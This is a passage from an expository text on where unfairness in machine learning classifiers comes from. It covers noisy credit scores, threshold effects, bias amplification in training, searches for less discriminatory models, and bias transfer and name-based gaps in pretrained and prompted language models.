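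Much of the difference came from the contents of applicants' credit files. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The researchers sorted the files into nine types by how thin they were, whether they included a mortgage and how serious any past defaults were. The mix of file types accounted for 46% of the minority gap and 53% of the low-income gap.

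Thin files and past defaults both contribute to this result, though people often summarise it as a problem of thin files. Among minority applicants, 43% had thin files and 53% had a serious default on record, compared with 30% and 32% of other applicants. Scores predict less well for people with past defaults, even though their files may contain plenty of information.

The rest of the gap was largest among people with no recorded defaults. Adding data on unreported payday loans left the gap unchanged, so those loans did not explain it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make their first default harder to predict from any credit file.

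### What equal precision would change

To estimate how much this noise affects approvals, Blattner and Nelson built a model of lenders who shrink noisy signals as in the worked example. The model needed the default rate of borderline applicants, whom lenders only just approve. American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. These extra loans go to borderline applicants, so if a bank makes ten and three default, the borderline default rate is 30%. The estimated rates were 6.9% for minority applicants and 6.3% for others, so there was no clear sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

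In the fitted model, the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Giving both groups equally precise scores raised the minority approval rate from 37% to 45% and narrowed the gap with other applicants from 17 to 9 percentage points. Lenders approved fewer than half of minority applicants, so the direction of the effect agrees with the worked example, in which noise lowers a group's approval rate when the approval threshold is high.

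For low-income applicants, the approval gap shrank only from 17.8 to 17.0 points, probably because their scores were only 1.2 times as noisy. These results are simulated and depend on assumptions such as normally distributed risk and perfect competition among lenders. The simulation also left real differences in default risk unchanged.

### Later credit studies

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the conclusion that better models cannot help much. They combined a neural network with decision trees and trained it on 79 features from the credit files of a national sample. The model's AUC was 0.881 for minority consumers and 0.910 for others, compared with 0.802 and 0.864 for a conventional credit score, which cut the gap from 0.062 to 0.029. The gap between low-income consumers and others fell from 0.132 to 0.053. Their model lost much less accuracy than the credit score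 did on thin files and files with past defaults.

The two studies are partly compatible, because Blattner and Nelson's model also beat the commercial score for every group. They differ on how much a better model narrows the gap, perhaps because one covered mortgage applicants and the other covered everyone with a credit file. Albanesi and Vamossy had no individual data on race in their main sample, so they counted people as minority if they lived in a postal area where more than half of residents were Black or Hispanic. In a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was recorded, their model lowered minority borrowers' ranking by about one percentile relative to others, instead of raising it.

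In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on a debt within four years. The company that produces the score had reported no such racial bias, and Bakker and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to the company's use of postal areas to infer race.

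A score that ignores race and uses noisy features could produce this pattern, because it pulls everyone's score towards the same average and understates real differences between groups. Bakker and colleagues did not test that explanation, but found that scores understated the differences most for people in their early to mid-twenties, who have short credit histories. They attribute the gaps in average scores mainly to missed payments in early adulthood, most often on bills such as phone and electricity. More precise scores would help reliable borrowers whose scores now make them look risky, but would not remove those gaps and could widen them.

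### Measuring more about the poorly described group

Weak features are a likely source of a disparity if a group's error has levelled off, an audit has found its labels sound, and a separate model for the group does no better. A stronger model is worth trying first, since it needs no new data. If the gap remains, developers need new information about the group.

In the worked example, a second measurement of each member of B, with equally large but independent noise, would raise B's true positive rate at the 0.5 cut-off from 51% to 63%. Five such measurements would make B's information about as precise as A's. The noise has to be independent, so another score computed from the same credit file would add little. The new features could also be more useful for B than for A. Haider and colleagues recommend involving members of the group in choosing them, because developers tend to pick features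 that work for people like themselves. They give the medical example of chest pain, which is the best-known symptom of a heart attack but is less typical in women.

Better information can also help when base rates differ. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) shows that a group with a lower base rate can reach the other group's true positive rate only if the classifier selects more of the group than its base rate would justify or makes more informative predictions for that group than for the other.

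Some information does not exist until an institution creates it. People without a credit history struggle to get the loans that would build one, so their files still contain little. Blattner suggested to Stanford's business school that lenders approve some applicants with low scores and see who repays. This would supply the missing repayment data and give those applicants a longer record for the next lender to consider.

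A pilot on a few thousand people can show whether a new feature improves predictions for the group before anyone pays to collect it for everyone. If no candidate feature helps, the outcome may be harder to predict in that group, for example because it depends on future job losses. Better measurement is also likely to lower the group's selection rate when the cut-off is low. At a cut-off of −0.5, making B's signals as precise as A's would reduce B's approval rate from 77% to 71%, because the lender would refuse more of the unsuitable applicants it now approves.

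## What the learning algorithm adds

Two learning algorithms trained on the same data could produce classifiers with different disparities between groups, even if the team has checked its labels, collected enough examples of every group and found informative features. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the algorithm itself a source of bias, partly because they mean different things by "algorithm".

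### The dispute over data

In June 2020, a picture spread on Twitter showing a blurred photograph of Barack Obama that a photo-sharpening tool had turned into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the tool had learned from photographs of mainly white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if it learned from a Senegalese data set. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, disagreed. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) quotes a talk she gave that month, in which she said that fairness "is not just about datasets, and it's not just about math", but also about society.

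Good evidence supports LeCun's view. In the care management study, for example, Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients by changing only the label.

In a 2021 article, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker argued that bias can come from the algorithm as well as the data. She noted that developers already know their choice of model type, loss function and training settings affects how well a model performs on test data. Those choices can also affect which people the model misclassifies.

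In the philosophical analysis *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) attributes part of the dispute over whether algorithms can be biased to different meanings of the word "algorithm". The idea of a biased algorithm sounds absurd if the word means pure mathematics, but is uncontroversial if it means a whole system in use, such as police face recognition. Stinson uses an intermediate meaning, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that such rules can be biased even when the data are correct.

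Even a rule as simple as alphabetical order can disadvantage one group. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area sorted online pupils into classes by surname and then hired teachers too slowly. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for lessons to start. The records were accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay. The same rule does no harm at a conference registration desk, where everyone gets the same service.

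Stinson's other main example is the model that adjusted British school-leaving grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It used every school's past results, so no school was missing from the data. But if a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, the model could not give that grade to anyone there, however good their own record was.

Both sides can be right about the same case, since changing either the data or the algorithm may shrink a disparity. LeCun said the sharpening tool made *everyone* look white, but its training photographs showed *mainly* white people. A tool that reproduced the mix in its data would have produced some other faces too, so the algorithm may have contributed to the result.

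### How a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap

A classifier can assign everyone in a group the outcome that is correct for only a majority of them. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, and that the features show only which group an applicant belongs to. The correct predicted probability of repayment is then 0.6 for everyone in A and 0.4 for everyone in B. A lender who approves applicants above 0.5 accepts all of A and none of B. The groups' repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points, but their approval rates differ by 100.

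No other rule using these features is more accurate. The lender's decisions are correct for 60% of each group. If it instead approved a random 60% of A and 40% of B, it would preserve the 20-point gap but be correct only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The scores differ by 20 points, just as the groups do, so the amplification comes from the threshold and depends on where it is set. At a threshold of 0.3 the lender would approve everyone, and at 0.7 it would approve nobody, so in both cases the approval gap would be zero.

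It also depends on the other features. Suppose the lender adds a test that is equally reliable for people who would repay and people who wouldn't, and keeps the threshold at 0.5.

| How often the test is right | Selection rate, A and B | Gap in selection rates | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100%, 0% | 100 points | 100 points |
| 55% | 100%, 0% | 100 points | 100 points |
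| 70% | 54%, 46% | 8 points | 0 points |
| 90% | 58%, 42% | 16 points | 0 points |
| 100% | 60%, 40% | 20 points | 0 points |

If the test is right less than 60% of the time, its result doesn't change the decision the lender would make from group membership alone. Above 60%, the lender approves whoever passes, and the gap in approval rates is smaller than the gap in base rates unless the test is perfect. This amplification is therefore most likely when the features predict group membership well but add little other information about the outcome. A lender could remove it by changing the data (collecting better features) or the decision rule (not applying a hard cut-off to weak scores).

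### What counts as amplification

Researchers use "amplification" for several comparisons that can give different results. The earlier lending table, in which the lender approved 56% of group A and 30% of group B, illustrates them.

| Measure | What it compares | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between gaps | Gap in selection rates, minus the gap in recorded base rates | 26 − 20 = 6 points |
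| Change in the ratio | A's selection rate divided by B's, against the same ratio for base rates | 1.87 against 1.5 |
| Amplification factor *k* | Gap in accuracy when one model learns from both groups, divided by the gap when each group has its own model | Requires training separate models |

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, adapt the difference between gaps from a 2021 measure by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, and show which errors produce it. With each kind of error expressed as a share of the whole group, the difference equals

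(wrong approvals in A − wrong approvals in B) + (wrong refusals in B − wrong refusals in A)

The lender wrongly approves 8% of A and 6% of B, and wrongly refuses 12% of A and 16% of B. These differences of 2 and 4 points add up to 6 points of amplification, two thirds of which comes from wrongly refusing more of B than of A.

This measure and the ratio both use the recorded labels as the standard, so a model that perfectly copied a prejudiced manager's decisions would show no amplification.

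The factor *k* is based on accuracy, so it can fail to reflect large differences in who gets loans. The lender is right about 80% of A and 78% of B, a gap of 2 points, but the equal opportunity difference is 20 points. If separate models had a gap of 1 point, *k* would be 2. Because both gaps are so small, a slight change in either would change *k* a lot.

### Training groups together and apart

Training may neglect a group that is hard for the model to learn, even when the groups are equally large and have the same base rate. Bell and Sagun (2022) tested this in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of animals, plants and objects.

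Bell and Sagun found that the difficulty of distinguishing two categories of pictures depended on the model as well as the pictures. They ranked pairs of categories by how well each of several models distinguished them, and the rankings agreed only partly. The distance between two categories' average pictures explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. An audit of the data alone would therefore not have shown which pairs a given model would distinguish poorly.

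They then built classification tasks with an easy group and a hard one. In one task, the easy group was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group was carnivores and medium-sized mammals. Flowers and carnivores shared one label, and aquatic and medium-sized mammals shared the other. Each group had the same number of pictures and the same mix of labels, so a gap between the groups could not come from one having fewer pictures or from a link between group and label.

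Bell and Sagun trained a separate model on each group and measured the gap in test accuracy, then did the same with one model of the same type trained on both groups. With ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the gap was larger after joint training, mainly because the network did worse on the hard group. It eventually classified every training picture in both groups correctly, but it learned the hard group more slowly and remained less accurate on new pictures from that group. A lack of data cannot easily explain the larger gap, since the joint model had twice as many pictures as either separate model.

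To estimate *k*, they repeated the comparison on 30 such tasks and fitted a line to the results. *k* was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network. If separate training leaves a gap of 10 points, joint training would leave about 12 with ResNet-18 and about 8 with LeNet. If these margins are standard errors, like those in the study's charts, the ResNet-18 estimate is less than two standard errors above 1, so it is less certain that ResNet-18 widens the gap than that LeNet narrows it.

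The simpler models that did not amplify the gap were also less accurate overall, so LeNet's result does not make it the better choice. Bell and Sagun suggest that these models may have been too simple to learn the task and so performed about equally poorly for both groups.

The other design choices they tested on ResNet-18 had mixed effects:

- **Width.** Widening the network's layers brought *k* down to nearly 1.
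- **Training time.** *k* peaked at about 1.2 early in training, then settled slightly above 1. Early stopping, which developers use to save time or avoid overfitting, could therefore leave a model near its worst point.
- **Penalties.** Penalising large weights made almost no difference. Penalising outputs that change sharply with small changes in the input lowered *k* below 1.

Compression, which shrinks a trained model so that it needs less computing power, may also contribute to unequal outcomes, since Hooker identifies examples that models often stop classifying correctly after compression.

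### Faces and household objects

Bell and Sagun also looked for amplification in two sets of real photographs. One was FairFace, in which annotators recorded each person's apparent race and age. The researchers took equal numbers of faces from each racial group, matched the groups' ages, and trained ResNet-18 to sort the faces into nine age ranges. It was least accurate for faces annotated as Black, and the gap between them and each other group was larger after joint training than after separate training in all but one comparison. For faces annotated as white, joint training made the differences from other groups smaller than expected.

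The other dataset, Dollar Street, contains pictures of objects in homes around the world. The groups were household income quartiles, and the model had to recognise 138 kinds of object. Joint training widened the gaps between the poorest quartile and the others, but slightly narrowed those between the richest quartile and the middle two. This evidence is weaker because, although the groups had equal numbers of pictures, they had different mixes of objects.

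Bell and Sagun substantially reduced the gap in FairFace by using about 1.6 times as many Black-annotated faces. Showing the network the existing Black-annotated faces twice as often also helped, but less. The data had been balanced to begin with, so an auditor who looked only for under-represented groups would not have recommended either step.

The factor *k* also measures the algorithm's contribution imperfectly, because joint and separate training use the same type of model and differ only in whether the other group's examples are present. A *k* above 1 therefore describes how this algorithm handles this particular mixture of groups.

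### When balanced groups produce amplification

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) calculates when joint training should widen a gap. The researchers studied a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, and varied its number of parameters to imitate neural networks of different sizes. In their setup, each group has normally distributed features, its own true relation between features and outcome, and its own amount of random noise in the labels. The calculation gives each group's expected error when the numbers of features, parameters and examples are all very large, and simulations matched it closely.

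The theory predicts that amplification can occur with groups of equal size, as Bell and Sagun found. Whether amplification occurs depends on the size of the model relative to the data. Suppose there are 5,000 examples from each group and more than 10,000 features.

| Parameters in each model | What happens | Effect on the ratio of joint to separate gaps |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 | Each separate model has just enough parameters to fit its own 5,000 examples exactly, noise included | The separate gap swells, so the ratio falls below 1 |
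| About 10,000 | The joint model has just enough parameters to fit all 10,000 examples exactly | The joint gap swells, so the ratio peaks above 1 |
| Far more than 10,000 | All the models have parameters to spare | The ratio declines but stays above 1 |

The last two rows resemble the decline that Bell and Sagun saw as they widened ResNet-18. The first two rows also show that the ratio depends partly on the comparison, because the separate models have half as much data and become unstable at a different size.

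Training one model on both groups can also help the worse-off group. Subramonian and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that they coloured red or green at random. They trained networks to tell whether a digit was below five, using training data in which 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones had the wrong label. When each colour had its own network, the green network was much less accurate because more of its labels were wrong. A single network trained on both colours did almost equally well on each. A digit's shape means the same thing in either colour, so the cleaner red labels also helped the network classify green digits.

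The theory and the earlier experiments disagree about the effect of training time. In the theory, a briefly trained model has a ratio near 1, and the ratio generally rises with further training if the model has more parameters than examples. Bell and Sagun saw an early peak followed by a decline. The theory represents training time indirectly, through the strength of the penalty on large weights, and covers only linear models. It may therefore leave out whatever makes an image network learn easy pictures first. Neither result settles whether early stopping is harmful for a different model, so a developer would need to record the gap throughout training to find out.

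### Why training learns the majority first

When one group is much smaller, there is a more direct reason for it to fall behind. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the average loss. The paper splits that loss into one part from the majority and one from the minority.

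A small group adds little to the average loss, so it has little influence on each training step. Bachoc and colleagues proved that if the minority's part of the total loss is small enough, almost every step that reduces the total also reduces the majority's part. The exceptions lie close to the points where the majority's loss has levelled off and its influence is weak enough for the minority's to change the direction of the step. The two groups' combined influence is also weak there, so progress is slow.

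A model with a single parameter *x* shows the effect. Let the majority's part of the loss be *x*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the minority's part 0.01(*x* − 100)²/2, which is lowest at 100. The total is lowest at about 0.99. Suppose training starts at −200 and each step is 0.01 times the slope of the total. The parameter takes about 525 steps to cover the 200 units to 0, the best value for the majority, and about 230 more to cover nine tenths of the remaining 0.99 units.

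The example also shows that longer training can help only as far as the model is flexible enough to fit both groups. Even at 0.99, the model is still far from the 100 that would suit the minority, because one parameter cannot fit both.

Bachoc and colleagues trained a large network on images of the majority group alone, then continued training it on images of everyone. The second stage changed the parameters by only 0.6% but took 469 passes through the data.

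Further experiments measured how long a model took to classify 90% of all its training examples correctly, and how much longer it took to reach 90% for a rare group.

| Data and rare group | Share of the data | Extra training for the rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images: bluish scenes | 3% | 45% |
| Adult: women with high incomes | 3% | 416% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs: one category, ResNet-18 | 0.1% | 292% |
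| CIFAR-10 photographs: one category, ResNet-101 | 0.1% | 145% |

If the model for Adult needed 100 passes to reach 90% overall, it would need 516 to reach 90% for high-income women. Larger models generally needed less extra training. ResNet-101, for example, needed less than ResNet-18.

These rare groups differ from the usual demographic minorities. The photographs belong to a rare category, and the rare group in Adult contains only high-income women, with low-income women counted in the majority. Accuracy on that group is therefore women's true positive rate. The figures are averages over only three runs and measure accuracy on training examples, and a network can memorise rare examples without getting better at new ones. They show that a training run can look finished before the network has learned a rare group, but not how much decisions about new people would improve with longer training.

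### Test answers and COMPAS scores

Two studies from 2026 report that models widened gaps already present in their labels. Wang and colleagues examined automated scoring of short written answers in a Californian eighth-grade science test. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. Pupils who were still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers and rarely got the top score.

The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each. To imitate a small testing programme, they used only 1% of the training data, about 1,400 answers per question. They adapted BERT, an existing language model, to predict the scores, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. The gap in top scores between other pupils and English learners was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points (3.4% to 9.0%) wider in the model's scores than in the human ones. The increase was statistically significant for all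 five questions.

The paper describes the human gap in one place as the gap in the training data and elsewhere as a comparison of human and model scores, but the division into types of error works only if both gaps come from the same answers. A sample of 1,400 would also give an imprecise estimate of the human gap, since it would contain only about 200 answers by English learners.

Wang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the scarcity of top-scoring answers by English learners. When they added 20 more real answers of this kind to the training data, the excess fell from 1.0 to 0.2 points for one question, but hardly changed for another and rose slightly for a third. Adding 20 artificial answers, which combined the content of other pupils' best answers with the style of English learners, reduced the excess for four of the five questions. Scarcity probably plays a part, but they report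 no results for models trained on all the available answers, which would have tested this more directly. The scoring models also stopped training once overall accuracy no longer improved, and Bachoc and colleagues' results suggest that this could disadvantage a rare group.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai studied the COMPAS data published by ProPublica. They report that Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high-risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on that data. They conclude that common models worsen racial bias in the data they are trained on, and that COMPAS itself probably does so by at least as much.

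The comparison Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe does not support their conclusion about COMPAS. They trained their model to predict COMPAS's own risk rating, with scores of 6 to 10 counted as high, rather than whether a defendant was later arrested. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained to imitate COMPAS exaggerated a racial difference in COMPAS's ratings, but not whether COMPAS exaggerated differences in the data its developers used to build it. They attribute the amplification to bias in arrest records, but applying a threshold to imperfect predictions could produce it whatever the source of the labels.

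The result also depends on measuring the disparity as a ratio rather than a difference. Suppose 40% of Black defendants and 19.3% of others were labeled high-risk in the data, and the model predicted high risk for 32% and 12%. The ratio would rise from 2.07 to about 2.66, as in the study, but the difference would shrink slightly, from 20.7 to 20 percentage points. A model that predicts the less common outcome too rarely for every group can easily have this effect.

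### Equally accurate models with different gaps

A learning algorithm can amplify a disparity, but it can also raise or lower it by chance, because repeated training produces different models. This matters in American law because a firm may be liable if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory policy that would serve its business equally well. Some legal scholars therefore argue that firms should search for less discriminatory algorithms. One simple way is to retrain a model many times and pick the version with the smallest gap between groups among those that are accurate enough.

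Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much such a search could achieve. They used Adult, Folktables and a set of American mortgage applications, with three common types of model. From each data set they drew a sample of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models of each type on different random parts of it. They repeated this with 45 samples. They measured every model's selection rates and accuracy on the full data set, so the results reflect real differences between models rather than chance variation in a small test set.

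The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the models with the largest and smallest gaps, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. A firm could therefore often choose a model with a smaller gap and lose little accuracy. The main exception was random forest models on the mortgage data, where choosing the one with the smallest gap might lower accuracy by about 5%.

These ranges probably overstate the variation a large lender would find. They run from the lowest to the highest result across thousands of models, each trained on a slightly different part of a small sample. Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the hundreds of thousands or millions of records that lenders often have.

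A firm also needs to know when it can reasonably stop searching. The expected benefit of training one more model is

chance that it beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

If the models are independent draws from the same procedure, the chance that the next one beats the previous 60 is about 1 in 61. If a better model would typically narrow the gap by 1 percentage point, the expected benefit of training one more is about 0.016 points. In the experiments, the benefit fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in some cases after fewer than 10. A firm does not know these quantities in advance, so Hays and colleagues devised a method for calculating an upper limit on the remaining benefit as the search proceeds. The firm could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough. The method tended to continue the search for tens of models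 longer than necessary, and even longer with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

The selected model's measured gap will usually understate its true gap, because a search through many models also favours those whose gaps looked small on the test data by chance. A firm should therefore measure the gap again using data from people it did not use for training or selection. Retraining also explores only the models that one procedure tends to produce. If they all have large gaps, the firm would have to change the features, labels or model type to find a much smaller one.

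## Classifiers built on pretrained models

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from one set of examples, which their developers could inspect. Many classifiers now depend on a second set, because developers build them by adapting a *pretrained* model, which another organisation has trained on a very large general collection of text or images. Developers can adapt the model by *fine-tuning*, which continues the training on labelled examples of the task, such as comments marked as abusive or harmless. They can also use *prompting*, which leaves the model unchanged and describes the task in words, for example by telling it to read a job application and answer yes or no.

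If a classifier adapted from a pretrained model treats groups differently, the cause may be the task data, the pretraining data or both, and the developer can usually inspect only the task data. Researchers therefore study whether bias from pretraining persists after adaptation, an effect they call *bias transfer*.

As a rough model, suppose that fine-tuning takes a weighted average of the pretrained model's predictions and the pattern in the task data, with the pretrained model counting for as much as 500 examples. If the pretrained model underrates women by 10 points and the task data are unbiased, the classifier will underrate women by about 8 points after 128 examples, 3 points after 1,024 and 1 point after 4,096.

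If the pretrained model and the task data both underrate women by 10 points, the classifier will too, whatever *n* is. With an unbiased pretrained model, the classifier would still underrate women by 8.9 points after fine-tuning on 4,096 examples. Finding the same bias before and after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

### Early experiments on text and images

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed the pretrained model to test whether its biases transfer to the classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to sort over 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed, into 28 occupations. For each occupation, they divided the true positive rate for biographies that had used "she" by the rate for those that had used "he".

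To alter the bias from pretraining, researchers added random noise to the model's representations of words, applied a method for removing bias from those representations, or skipped pretraining. The differences between occupations stayed much the same, and after the random changes they had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. Even with the bias-removal method, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

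The task data explained more than the pretrained model's bias did. When women's share of an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, the ratio of true positive rates was 6.5% higher on average. A reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one the bias-removal method produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

However, cleaning the task data did not solve the problem. Equalising the pronouns within each occupation barely changed the results, perhaps because the biographies still described men and women differently. In a second task, flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, Steed and colleagues deleted every training comment that mentioned certain groups. This removed the original pattern of false alarms only if the model had not been pretrained. They suspect that the pretrained model had learned from the web that words such as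 "gay" often appear in insults. But a model without pretraining learned the same bias from only a few such comments in the task data, so either dataset was enough to produce the disparity.

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found that whether an image model inherits bias from pretraining depends on the task. They pretrained one network to tell men from women in celebrity photographs, which tied its features closely to gender, and three comparison networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 photographs to recognise 11 other attributes, and compared the false positive rates for women and men.

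The first network was more biased than every comparison network on four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags). Classifiers were more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the task data or was harder to learn than gender. This effect faded with more examples, and the starting network stopped making a difference at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

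Small changes to the task data removed much of the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags, and a network pretrained without labels had a 46-point gap in false positive rates. Raising women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30% narrowed the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. Reweighting the existing photographs, which requires no new data, helped less.

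Fine-tuning could change all the parameters in these networks. Wang and Russakovsky note that an earlier study by Salman and colleagues found biases that persisted even when the task data lacked them, probably because that study kept some layers fixed. If a developer adapts only part of a large model to save money, the task data may therefore not overwrite the model's biases.

### Transfer in newer models

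*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, after fine-tuning, a model's bias can be unrelated to the bias of the pretrained model it was built on. The researchers studied 29 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They connected each version to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures or write captions. They then calculated 28 correlations between bias before and after this training, using different measures, tasks and attributes such as gender and skin tone. Bias did not transfer consistently for any measure, task or attribute.

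One likely reason is that the training made the different versions' internal representations more alike. But a correlation across 29 models has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weak transfer. The bias of a pretrained model is also hard to summarise in one number. For example, the version with the fourth-lowest gender bias over all images had the highest bias on pictures with guitars.

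The choice of pretraining data seems to affect bias in the pretrained model itself. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) found that CLIP models tended to be more biased if their developers had used sophisticated filters to select data that would improve performance. This is a correlation across existing models, so the filters may not be the cause.

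Pretraining may influence a language model's biases more than fine-tuning does. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compares versions of two language models, OLMo and T5, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Versions with the same pretraining had more similar biases than versions fine-tuned on the same instructions. However, the study measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment, and not differences between groups of people.

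### Why prompting preserves bias

Prompting gives the model no new training that could overwrite an association. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested how four language models decide which of two workers in a sentence a pronoun, such as "he" or "she", refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this both from the probabilities the model assigned to possible continuations and from its answers to a written question.

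The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. This is unsurprising, since both came from the same model. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. The bias can change in size even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22 to 10 percentage points when the researchers asked a question, but the same occupations remained the most biased.

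Asking the smaller Llama 3 8B to avoid bias had little effect. Telling it that the less common gender in each occupation was the majority reduced the average difference from 28 to 9 points, but no method worked consistently across models and groups.

Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after *instruction tuning*, a stage of fine-tuning in which developers teach a model to follow requests. The average difference fell from 41 to 34 points in Mistral 7B and from 31 to 29 in Falcon 40B. The patterns across occupations barely changed, with before-and-after correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, so most of the bias was already there after pretraining.

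### Screening job applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on a realistic hiring task. For 6,006 real American job postings, they invented pairs of applicants who differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. The models judged one applicant at a time, answering yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, and most also judged pairs of male and female applicants.

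The table shows gaps in selection rates for five of the models, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour white or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

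In a field experiment at 108 large American companies, human recruiters favoured white names by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured them by slightly more. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap.

The applicants in each pair differed only in name, so the names must have caused the gaps. The experiment does not show why the models responded to names. GPT-3.5-turbo may have learned its preference from text that reflects employers' behaviour, but nobody has retrained it on different text to check. The later models presumably also learned from such text, yet none significantly favoured white names.

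Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training (instruction tuning and other training after pretraining) reversed the gap. This explanation is plausible but untested. Developers may also have changed their pretraining data, and one model cannot represent all those released in 2023. Instruction tuning hardly changed the patterns of bias in Mistral and Falcon, which is slight evidence against the explanation, although those models did a different task.

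Other studies show how much the result depends on the setup. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models compared two equally qualified candidates. When the models could choose neither, they selected white applicants more often than Black applicants for software engineering jobs. The result was different when they had to choose one.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias from names in four models, including names associated with race and Indian castes. Their sample of 210 résumés may be too small to detect gaps of one or two points. When the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés significantly affected the choice. An employer would therefore have to test its own model with the prompts and jobs it uses.

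### Language models compared with survey data

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared differences between groups in ten language models with those in the American population. He used three national surveys, on drug use, health and income, and took 8,192 people from each. He divided each difference between groups into three parts:

- a direct effect of race or sex
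- an indirect effect through later circumstances, such as education
- a part due to background differences, such as age

He then replaced the survey data with the model's output in three steps. In the first, the model received a real person's details and supplied only the outcome, such as whether the person had diabetes. This step is closest to using a prompted model as a classifier. In the second, the model also made up the later circumstances, and in the third it made up everything. With three surveys, three parts and three steps, each language model produced 27 effects to compare with reality.

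Plečko called an effect amplified if it was larger than in the survey but in the same direction, dampened if it was smaller, and reversed if it pointed the other way.

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |
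| **Average of all ten models** | 33% | 47% | 20% |

The paper describes these as percentages of the effects that put a group at a disadvantage, but they match fractions of all 27 effects, including some that favour the group. The labels also don't account for the margin of error. In the drug survey, for example, the indirect effect of race was 0.2 ± 0.7 points, so its real direction is unknown and a "reversal" could be due to chance.

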